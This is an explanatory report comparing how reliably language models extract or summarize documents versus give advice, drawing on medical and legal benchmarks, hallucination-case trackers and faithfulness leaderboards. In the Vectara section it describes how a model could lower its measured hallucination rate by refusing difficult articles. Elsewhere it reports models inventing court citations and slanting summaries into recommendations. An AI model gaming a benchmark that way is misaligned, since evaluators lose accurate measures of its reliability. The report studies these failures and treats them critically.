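These are the latest published averages by category. The public leaderboard has since added newer models, and GPT-5 led it in February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). But the leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat each other, so its rankings don't show whether models write notes better than they support decisions.

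Every model scored higher on notes than on decision support, by 0.08 to 0.15. This gap is weak evidence that writing notes is the safer use, because MedHELM scores the two categories differently. For all six note benchmarks, a jury of three language models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. Ten of the 12 decision benchmarks have a fixed right answer, and most of these give no partial credit.

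Jury scoring gives partial credit even to seriously inaccurate notes. If all three jurors give a note 2 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 5 for clarity, it averages 3.7 out of 5, whereas a model that picks the wrong drug in a multiple-choice question gets zero for that question. Clarity also raises nearly every jury score, since each juror's average clarity rating was above 4.7.

The jury is also a weak check on notes in particular. In Bedi, Cui and colleagues' earlier preprint, *MedHELM* (2025), the jury's agreement with clinicians on the benchmark that involved writing notes was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.46. Both figures are very uncertain because the sample was only 31 notes. Across that benchmark and the other one where clinicians rated the same answers as the jury, its agreement with them was 0.47, slightly above their agreement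 with each other (0.43).

Two extraction-like tasks in MedHELM had very different results. Models did best of all on NoteExtract, which requires reorganizing a care plan into a set format. They did poorly at assigning billing codes to notes, which MedHELM scores against a reference list. Assigning billing codes is probably harder, but NoteExtract also has no reference answer, and its jury rates structure instead of completeness under the heading meant to catch omissions. A model could therefore leave a drug out of the care plan without losing marks under that heading.

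The patient communication scores are another reason to suspect the metrics. This category includes answering patients' medical questions, which is much closer to giving advice than writing notes is. The jury scores five of its eight benchmarks, and eight of the nine models scored higher on it than on notes.

The decision category also contains many tasks that aren't advice in the sense used here, such as calculating a risk score or finding a mistake in a note. One of its benchmarks, MedAlign, even includes requests to summarize a patient's asthma care plan. A few hard benchmarks also lower the category's average. DeepSeek R1's 12 decision scores average 0.70, but two of them are 0.35 and 0.22. Without those two, the average is 0.78, which more than halves the gap with its note score of 0.85.

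Some of the gap may still reflect a real difference in difficulty. Measuring that difference would require scoring notes and decisions by the same method, preferably for the same patients. Even then, the result wouldn't show which use is safer, because MedHELM doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer could do. Bedi and colleagues say future work could add a systematic assessment of harmful recommendations.

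## Reviewing contracts and researching the law

Lawyers use language models to search a supplied set of documents for particular clauses or files, which resembles filling in medical forms. They also use them to answer questions about what the law is or what a client should do, which resembles recommending treatment. A judge may publish an opinion pointing out that a chatbot invented a case, but a clause the model missed can go unnoticed for years.

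### Two questions about one purchase

Suppose a company wants to buy a small software firm, and the buyer's lawyers receive the firm's 200 customer contracts. They first need to know which contracts let a customer leave if the firm is sold. Software turns the scanned pages into text, and a language model reads each contract and either quotes the relevant clause or reports that there isn't one. A lawyer then reads the quotations. The 200 files contain everything needed for the answer, although the clause may appear under the heading "Assignment" and never mention a sale.

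The model finds such a clause in the largest customer's contract. The lawyers now want to know whether that customer could actually end the contract, and what the buyer should do about it. To determine whether the customer could end it, a model has to work out which state's law governs the contract, find the relevant statutes and court decisions, check that they are still in force, and apply them to this sale. It isn't given a complete set of sources, and a correct answer can become wrong when the legislature changes the law. Even a perfect account of the law wouldn't settle what the buyer should do. The buyer could ask for the customer's consent, offer a lower price or drop the purchase, and the choice depends partly on how much risk the buyer will accept.

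Most published tests of legal research stop at the account of the law. Their scores are therefore only partial evidence about advice.

### Tools and lawyers on the same documents

Vals AI's *Industry Reports* include the Vals Legal AI Report, a February 2025 study that gave four commercial tools and a group of lawyers the same tasks. US law firms supplied the questions, documents and ideal answers, and a language model graded each response against a list of required elements. The lawyers thought they were doing ordinary work for a client. These are the scores, in percent, for the tasks closest to extraction, summarization and advice:

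| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| Questions about a document | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarization | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
| Redlining | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 65.0 | – |

Data extraction meant copying the requested text word for word and giving its location. The tools were reliable when a short document had one clearly labelled clause, but they had trouble when the relevant text was scattered. When asked for any text disclaiming warranties, every tool found at least one of the three separate clauses in the expected answer, but none found all three. Checking that the returned clauses appeared in the contract would not have revealed the missing ones.

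For another question, the tools and the lawyers had to find "most favored nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms as good as anyone else's. The contract never used that phrase, but one sentence promised the client access to staff "no less favorable" than other customers had. CoCounsel and the lawyers found that sentence. Harvey returned an irrelevant passage, and the other two tools found nothing.

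The lawyers were not a demanding standard. On the hardest extraction question, which required 40 fields from three credit agreements, they got 39.2% right, compared with 61.7% for CoCounsel. They also lost marks for short answers. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, they correctly said yes but left out that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach, which all the tools mentioned.

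Redlining means proposing changes to a contract or explaining someone else's, so it is the task here closest to advice. Both tools that attempted it did worse there than on anything else in the table, while the lawyers did best. (Vals AI gives Harvey's score as 59.4% elsewhere in the report, but the published task average matches 65.0%.) This fits the usual assumption that tools are worse at advice, but only loosely. Many questions specified exactly which standard wording to match, and the tools lost some marks because they couldn't separate the inserted text from the original in a formatted document. There were only 20 redlining questions, and vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. The tools are also old by now. Vincent AI came out in October 2023, and CoCounsel 2.0 and Oliver followed in August and September 2024.

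### Finding documents for a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its files and hand over the relevant ones. The law firm Redgrave compared two ways of doing this on about 45,000 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes these documents as a deliberately difficult set. In the first method, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, a generative AI tool from the company Relativity. In the second, 24 reviewers read documents in an order chosen by older machine-learning software, which learned from their decisions. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the first method took 18 hours of one lawyer's time and the second took 1,123 hours.

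To measure what each method missed, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and judged 73 of them relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, give the precision and recall, which correspond to these counts in the sample:

| | Flagged | Relevant and flagged | Relevant but missed | Precision | Recall |
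|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 224 | 64 | 9 | 29% | 88% |
| Reviewers with older software | 120 | 47 | 26 | 39% | 64% |

aiR's precision is 64 out of 224, and its recall is 64 out of 73. Scaled up to the whole collection, aiR would have flagged about 7,200 irrelevant documents and missed about 400 relevant ones, while the reviewers would have flagged about 3,300 irrelevant documents and missed almost 1,200 relevant ones. Missing a relevant document can do more harm than flagging an irrelevant one, which only wastes a little of somebody's time. The missed document could be the email that proves the company knew its marketing was illegal, and neither side would know to ask for it.

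Cormack and Grossman object that the two methods did different jobs. The human reviewers could reject a document that the older software had found, whereas nobody could overrule aiR. When the reviewers' decisions were final for both, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for aiR. Without those decisions, recall was 97.2% for the older software and 88% for aiR, although the older software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Human filtering lowered recall by about 30 percentage points with either tool.

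The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because deciding whether a document was relevant took legal judgement. It had to show someone obeying, breaking or recklessly ignoring US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had marked relevant. After seeing aiR's reasoning, he also changed his mind about ten documents he had first marked irrelevant. Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether those changes corrected real mistakes or whether he had only found the reasoning persuasive.

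The reviewers' own quality check missed the problem. It sampled the documents that the process had set aside and indicated that the team had found 100% of the relevant material. The check could not detect documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected, and the software learned from those mistakes as if they were correct. The method was long established, and courts accept it. Redgrave learned the real figure only because it had an expert read a random sample of all the documents.

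### Clauses cut short and clauses missed

The same trade-off appears in contracts. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to find 41 kinds of clause in 102 real contracts, a total of 4,128 questions. For about 70% of the questions, the contract had no such clause and the right response was "no related clause". When the clause existed, a model got credit only if its quotation covered all the text that trained law students had marked.

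GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, had the highest F1 scores, at about 64%. Liu and colleagues also published F2 scores, which give more weight to recall. From the two scores, GPT-4.1's recall works out to about 69% and its precision to about 60%. So it failed on roughly 31% of the clauses that existed. It wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7% of them, or nearly one clause per contract. For the other 24%, it returned some text but not the whole marked passage.

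Some of those partial answers may have lacked only a few harmless words, but others could reverse the meaning. If a contract says "The supplier's liability is limited to $1 million, except for losses of customer data", a model that stops at the comma has quoted accurately but left out the exception that a customer such as a hospital would care about most.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite tradeoff. It wrongly answered "no related clause" for only 1.1% of existing clauses, but its precision was about 38%, which reduced its F1 to 50%. That precision implies that it returned text for about half the questions where the contract had no such clause. A buyer's lawyer might still prefer it, because an unnecessary quotation takes seconds to dismiss and even an incomplete one leads to the right page, while a wrong "no related clause" gives the lawyer no passage to check. The smaller open models that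 law firms can run privately were often more prone to this error, and one version of Qwen3 8B made it for 31% of existing clauses.

Finding a clause is also easier than recognizing that it is bad for the client. *XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026), a paper on a model specialized in Japanese law, tests the harder skill. The model receives a scenario and one clause proposed by the other side, and must list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 grades the answer against three to six points taken from official commentary on model contracts.

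After extra training on contracts, the model covered 24% of those points in review, about half as much as Claude Opus. It was weakest on clauses tilted against the client, which are the main reason to have a contract reviewed. It scored 83% when it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. In a review, the model has no such list to work from and has to notice what a fairer clause would have said, even though the contract may not include that protection at all.

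### Answering questions about the law

Legal publishers have promoted RAG over their own databases of real cases as a way to stop models from inventing cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) was the first preregistered test of such tools, meaning that the researchers fixed their methods in advance. The tools hallucinated less than general-purpose chatbots, but still at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study counted both false statements of law and citations to real sources that did not support the claim as hallucinations. The products have changed since then, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

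In the second Vals study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about US law in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders did not take part. The study therefore can't show whether their tools have become more reliable.

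Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, citation quality 40% and clarity 10%. An answer that cited the right statute but reached the wrong conclusion could therefore get at least 40%. On accuracy alone, all four AI products scored about 80% when they gave a response. Graders awarded up to three points and took some away for omissions and smaller errors, so this score doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong.

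Some failures were serious, though. One question asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three states as of March 2025 and included a note that Colorado's repeal of its law would take effect on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses in July, so an answer copied faithfully from a March document would already have been out of date. ChatGPT named the two states whose laws were still in force, and none of the specialist tools mentioned Colorado. On average, scores were 14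 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

AI scored higher on research (74% to 78%) than on extraction (64% to 75%) in the two Vals studies, but this doesn't show that it is better at research. No product took part in both studies, and one used a machine grader that passed or failed each required element while the other used human graders who gave partial credit. Neither study weighted errors by how much they would harm a client.

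### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

A model can cite a court decision that doesn't exist, or cite a real decision for something the court never held. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch the first error by searching for the case name, but catching the second requires reading the decision. Misdescribing a real case is a failure to summarize a document faithfully, so some legal research errors are the same kind as those in hospital summaries.

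The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which lawyers who used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that did not exist and misrepresented others. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

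*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a brief can still misdescribe cases after its false quotations are corrected. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) follows the dispute from the filing to the penalty. In January 2026, the defendants complained to the court that the plaintiffs' brief included made-up quotations and made-up rules of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with a generative AI tool and had not checked the citations, and he filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

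The lawyer headed his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained over 200 staff and adopted a policy on using AI. Brinsa reports that the court did not sanction the firm but made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself. All the cited cases were real, so a program that only checked whether each case existed would have approved both versions of the brief. The opponents, who had a reason to look for errors, found them by reading the decisions.

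Even a second round of checking can miss fake citations, which are the easier error to catch. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more.

Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) analyzed incidents up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That order may partly reflect how easy each type is to spot.

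### Counting the errors that courts noticed

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected such incidents since April 2025. His database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With some exceptions, a case qualifies only if a court or tribunal, not just an opponent, has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material.

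The quarterly numbers have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

He may be right, but the count can't establish it, because a case reaches the database only after several things have happened:

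recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × chance of a hallucination × chance that someone notices × chance that the court addresses it × chance that Charlotin finds the decision

The error rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. If there were a million, 2,334 cases would be 0.2% of them. If there were 100,000, it would be 2.3%, and undetected errors would raise either figure. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, but this may not mean that errors became less common. Even if the number of errors hadn't changed, there would be about the same drop if judges had grown used to them and now mentioned 40% of them in writing instead of 50%. Late additions could also raise the totals for recent quarters.

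Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often. His collection also includes suspected and disputed incidents.

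Researchers have measured hallucinated citations better in scientific papers than in court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Because the audit started with all the references, not only those someone had complained about, it could support an error rate. A similar audit of court filings could count invented cases, but a program looking only for nonexistent cases would have missed the errors that remained in the Delaware brief.

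### Errors that stay private

No comparable public database seems to exist for clauses that models failed to find. Contract reviews are confidential, and in a purchase, the seller's lawyer has no reason to check the buyer's internal report for mistakes. A missed clause matters only if something triggers it, such as a customer leaving or a product failing. That may take several years, and the people involved may then settle quietly or never learn that a model did the first review. In litigation, the side that should have received a document can hardly object to its absence without knowing that it exists.

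The eventual loss from a missed flaw can be large. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which tests whether models detect flaws planted in contracts, opens with a dispute involving the builder Perini Corp. In 1992, New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld an award of $14.5 million against Perini for the profits a casino had lost through delays. The award was more than 20 times Perini's $600,000 fee for managing the work, and the contract had no clause excluding liability for lost profits. No AI was involved, but a reviewer who overlooked the missing clause would have left Perini exposed to that loss.

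Penalties for false citations look small beside that. In addition to the $2,500 and $5,000 payments, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. But the client may lose much more than the lawyer pays. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2023 case in Charlotin's database, a person without a lawyer submitted two fabricated cases, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees. In all these cases, somebody caught the error. If a judge accepts a false account of a real decision, the client on the other side may lose without anyone knowing why.

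Most legal advice never reaches a court either. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she can't end her lease, she may keep paying rent. No opponent reads that answer, so the mistake is as invisible as a missed clause. False citations have become public because lawyers filed them in court, where an opponent and a judge could check them, and advice given in private doesn't get that check.

The evidence on severity is therefore the weakest part of any comparison between the two uses in law. One large award shows that a gap in a contract can be expensive, but not how often models overlook such gaps or how often the gaps lead to a loss. The sanctions show what happens after false law is detected, but they do not show how much goes undetected. A direct test would ask one tool to find the clauses in a set of contracts and to recommend what the client should do about those same contracts, and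 lawyers would then estimate the cost of each error. Neither Vals study did this, and ContractEval counts a missed renewal date the same as a missed limit on liability.

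## Answering from a supplied text and answering from memory

A model given a contract and asked about its notice period can copy the answer from the page. If someone asks what notice period the law requires and supplies no documents, the model has to rebuild the answer from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. This difference is the main technical reason to expect extraction to be more reliable than advice, which usually draws on general knowledge as well as the document. Researchers have traced parts of the copying process inside models and have used public benchmarks to test the same models with and without a source.

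### How a model copies, and how it recalls

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, its attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text, and its feed-forward layers add associations learned in training. To write "1.6" after "Current creatinine" on the clinic's form, the model needs attention heads that pick out that number in the note.

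*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified attention heads that copy from the supplied text. In the test, the model answers a question about a short sentence hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains that a head's score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that it copies from the hidden sentence, so a head that copies seven of ten tokens scores 0.7. According to *DySCO* (2026), these retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads.

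Because there are so few retrieval heads, they are easy to damage. Some methods save memory by discarding part of the text a model has stored while it works, and the 2024 paper attributes these methods' factual errors to the loss of retrieval heads. The score also explains word-for-word copying better than it explains summarization, because it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage.

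Without a source, the model depends on recall, which often fails even for facts the model has learned. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in a context like the one where it would have appeared in training. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them when asked in several different ways. Letting the models write out intermediate steps before answering cut the failures to 11% or 12%.

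The models had more trouble recalling obscure facts than well-known ones, although they had stored them almost as often. They also had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of the training text, such as asking for a person by their achievement. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. A supplied document may help in a similar way, by putting the answer in front of the model. The comparison with memory hardly applies to facts about one patient, since her creatinine was never in the training data and a model without the note could only guess.

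### When training overrides the page

A model may not use the answer even when the supplied text contains it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The copying heads may stop tracking the passage as the model writes, or the feed-forward layers may overwrite the passage's answer with something learned in training. If a note contains "ibuprofen 4000 mg", a model might write 400 because that dose was far more common in its training data. The small model that reported aspirin in more than 90% of stroke procedures may have failed in this way.

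Models seem to rarely override a supplied text with a learned answer when the text is fluent and is their only source. *Three Regimes* cites an earlier experiment in which models followed such a passage 96% of the time even though it contradicted what they had learned. In the paper's own tests, four of the five models followed the passage in 97% to 100% of cases when they were least certain of the learned answer, and in 94% to 99% when they were most certain.

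A failure rate of a few percent may still matter, because these errors occur on unusual values. Most ibuprofen entries contain ordinary doses, and a model that ignored the page would often get those right by luck, but it would get the unusual doses wrong, which are the ones a doctor most needs to see.

A supplied text can also interfere with recall. *Three Regimes* describes an experiment in which researchers put an irrelevant passage before questions that six models could otherwise answer. In over 60% of cases, the model did not give the answer it had learned. A RAG system that fetches the wrong document might therefore do worse than one that fetches nothing.

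If some attention heads favor the supplied text and others favor memory, engineers could in principle suppress the second group for extraction work. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), which found copying easier to induce than recall, describes two earlier attempts to control which source a model uses. One team pruned selected heads. Another trained models to choose between the sources and found a single internal direction that could be adjusted to control the choice. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which "context heads" and "memory heads" swapped roles after a slight change in how strongly the text and the learned fact conflicted, so disabling one head is not a dependable fix. There is more support for a broader division between attention and feed-forward layers. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that in models that read images, attention favored what was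 in the picture and the feed-forward layers favored what the model had learned to expect.

### Two tests of faithfulness

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries since 2023. It introduced a harder version in late 2025, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are simple, such as a news story about panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a page from a processor manual. The prompt limits each summary to a fifth of the article's length and includes the rules "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

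Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the whole summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, did best at launch, with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the calculation, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. For example, a model that hallucinates on 5% of 900 easy articles and 50% of 100 hard ones has a rate of 9.5%. If it refuses half the hard ones, the rate falls to 7.4%. Vectara guards against this by publishing the share of articles each model summarized and requiring at least 95% for its top-25 list, but the model in this example would still qualify, with exactly 95%.

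The detector also makes mistakes. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which presents another way to judge summaries for Vectara, reports that detectors like HHEM did poorly on a difficult set of human-annotated summaries. A language model that first read a few annotated summaries of the same article agreed with the annotators much more often. Vectara now uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may be better than the one tested, but small differences between models on Vectara's leaderboard deserve little weight.

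FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, uses a wider range of requests. People wrote prompts about documents in finance, medicine, law and other fields, and told the model to use only the document. These documents are also up to 32,000 tokens long. One question, about an analysis of federal marijuana prosecutions, is "What did the first circuit conclude?" Other tasks are to summarize or rewrite a document. The writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so the test contains little that resembles advice.

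The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a test in which language models judge each answer in two steps. They first check whether the answer properly addresses the request, and then whether the document fully supports it. The first step prevents a model from scoring well with a short answer that says almost nothing. The test uses several judges because a model tends to favor answers from models in its own family.

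When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples, the best model scored 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported a top score of 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team had kept the same prompts but replaced the judges, so the lower score doesn't show that models had become less faithful.

### The same models without a source

Cheng and colleagues also tested the same 15 models on recall. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions, such as the boiling point of a chemical or who played the harmonica on a television theme, and the models have no access to a search engine. The grading is adapted from SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test of short factual questions, and separates wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt. These are some of the results from December 2025:

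| Model | Fully supported answers from a document | Right answers from memory | Not attempted from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 1.9% |

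Eleven of the 15 models scored higher with a document, and the other four, including Gemini 3 Pro and o3, scored higher from memory. The two scores measure different things, because an answer from memory needs only one fact, while a document answer is long and fails if any part of it lacks support. The four exceptions therefore may not be evidence against the idea that copying is easier than recall.

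If a document answer contains 20 statements and errors are independent, a model that gets 98.2% of statements right would produce a fully supported answer about 70% of the time, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. If the same model answered 20 questions from memory with 76.4% accuracy, it would get all of them right less than 1% of the time. Under these assumptions, the model is far more accurate when it answers from a document than from memory.

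That calculation is biased against recall, though, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the candidate questions that all five open models they tried got wrong. The document prompts did not go through such a filter. A model that misses a quarter of the filtered questions would presumably miss far fewer of the ones people ordinarily ask, so the size of the gap between copying and recall remains unknown.

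The table gives better evidence that the two skills are separate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as faithful to documents as Gemini 3 Pro, but it correctly answered less than half as many questions from memory. A company that only wants to extract values from invoices may gain little from paying for a model that knows more.

Access to sources also seems to help the models that do worst from memory. In another part of the same suite, models using a search engine scored 60.0% to 83.8% on difficult questions, compared with 15.8% to 76.4% from memory. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-5 mini, a small model, scored 67.9% with search, higher than most of the large models scored from memory.

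A low score from memory can also reflect caution. GPT-5 mini got only 16% of the questions right, but it declined to answer most of the others, so it got about 16% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got about 22% wrong. Someone who would act on a wrong answer but could look up a missing one might prefer GPT-5 mini, even though it is the weaker model.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that makes this tradeoff part of its main score. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), an October update that dropped questions most models could answer, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

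Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. A net score of 46 therefore implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Fable 5.1's rate works out to about 22/32, or 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. So Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

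Hallucination rates on this test and on Vectara's leaderboard have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much safer it is to supply a document. The lowest rate on this test, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 3.3% on Vectara's leaderboard is a share of all the summaries it wrote.

### Harder documents and reasoning models

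Vectara changed its leaderboard partly because the best models' scores had become too similar. Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles, and several well-known reasoning models did worse than smaller models. Complex articles produced more hallucinations than simple ones, and longer articles generally produced more than short ones. The effect of length may be partly an artefact, because a summary can be up to one-fifth as long as its article, so longer articles allow longer summaries, and one bad sentence is enough to fail a summary.

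Reasoning may make models less faithful. One plausible reason is that thinking helps a model recall facts, as Calderon and Yona found, and some of those facts may then end up in a summary where they don't belong. A reasoning model may also draw a sound conclusion that the article never states, which most offices would welcome but Vectara's prompt forbids.

The FACTS results are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led on documents, and GPT-5 are both reasoning models, but so are the two lowest scorers, o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%). Newer models weren't consistently better either. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% on documents, below the older GPT-5's 69.6%. The model and how its maker trained it seem to matter more than whether it reasons. All these models are at least a year old, and anyone choosing a current one would need to test it on their own documents.

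### What a faithfulness score leaves out

Vectara's length limit would allow a summary of about seven words for the invented clinic note. "Woman, 72, three weeks of knee pain" fits and contains no hallucination, so it would count as a success even though it leaves out the drugs, the penicillin reaction and the rise in creatinine.

FACTS Grounding would work better if the doctor had asked about kidney function, because the summary would then fail the first step. If the request was only to "summarize this note", the judge would have to decide which facts a summary needs. Unlike NOHARM and NPC-RubricBench, the test was not built around lists of such facts.

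Another test in the FACTS suite shows that models with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. For questions about images, people listed the essential facts for each answer, and a judge checked separately whether the model covered them and whether it contradicted anything. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. Their overall accuracy was almost the same (46.1% and 44.1%), but Gemini 3 Pro omitted essential facts less often and GPT-5 stated false things less often, so a hospital might have good reasons to prefer either.

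Faithfulness scores also don't measure how serious an error is. Vectara counts a summary with one invented adjective the same as one with the wrong dose or one with ten errors. Neither Vectara's test nor FACTS Grounding penalizes a model for copying a mistake in the source, such as the mistyped creatinine.

### Advice without a false sentence

A summary can steer its reader even if it passes every check for support. Here are two summaries of the clinic note for a doctor who has to decide whether to renew the ibuprofen:

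> Woman, 72, with three weeks of knee pain. Takes ibuprofen, and lisinopril for blood pressure. No leg swelling.

> Woman, 72, taking ibuprofen and lisinopril. Creatinine 1.6 today, up from 1.0 in March.

The note supports every statement in both summaries. A doctor who reads only the first will probably renew the prescription, while one who reads only the second will probably stop it. Neither summary recommends anything, but the choice of facts has much of the effect of a recommendation.

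Wording can have a similar effect. Suppose a paper reports that 60% of the 80 patients who took a drug had less knee pain. A summary might shorten this to "the drug reduces knee pain", which omits who took it and how many improved. Rewording that as "doctors should offer the drug for knee pain" turns it into advice.

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models make these changes. They collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They classed a conclusion as "generalized" if it did at least one of the following:

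- It described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It stated a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared the number of summaries containing such a conclusion with the number of original texts that already had one. Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. The table gives the number of additional summaries that did, for a simple request to summarize, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies:

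| Model | Simple | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalize more. Peters and Chin-Yee tested them in March 2025, so the numbers are out of date, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a line in the prompt will keep summaries cautious.

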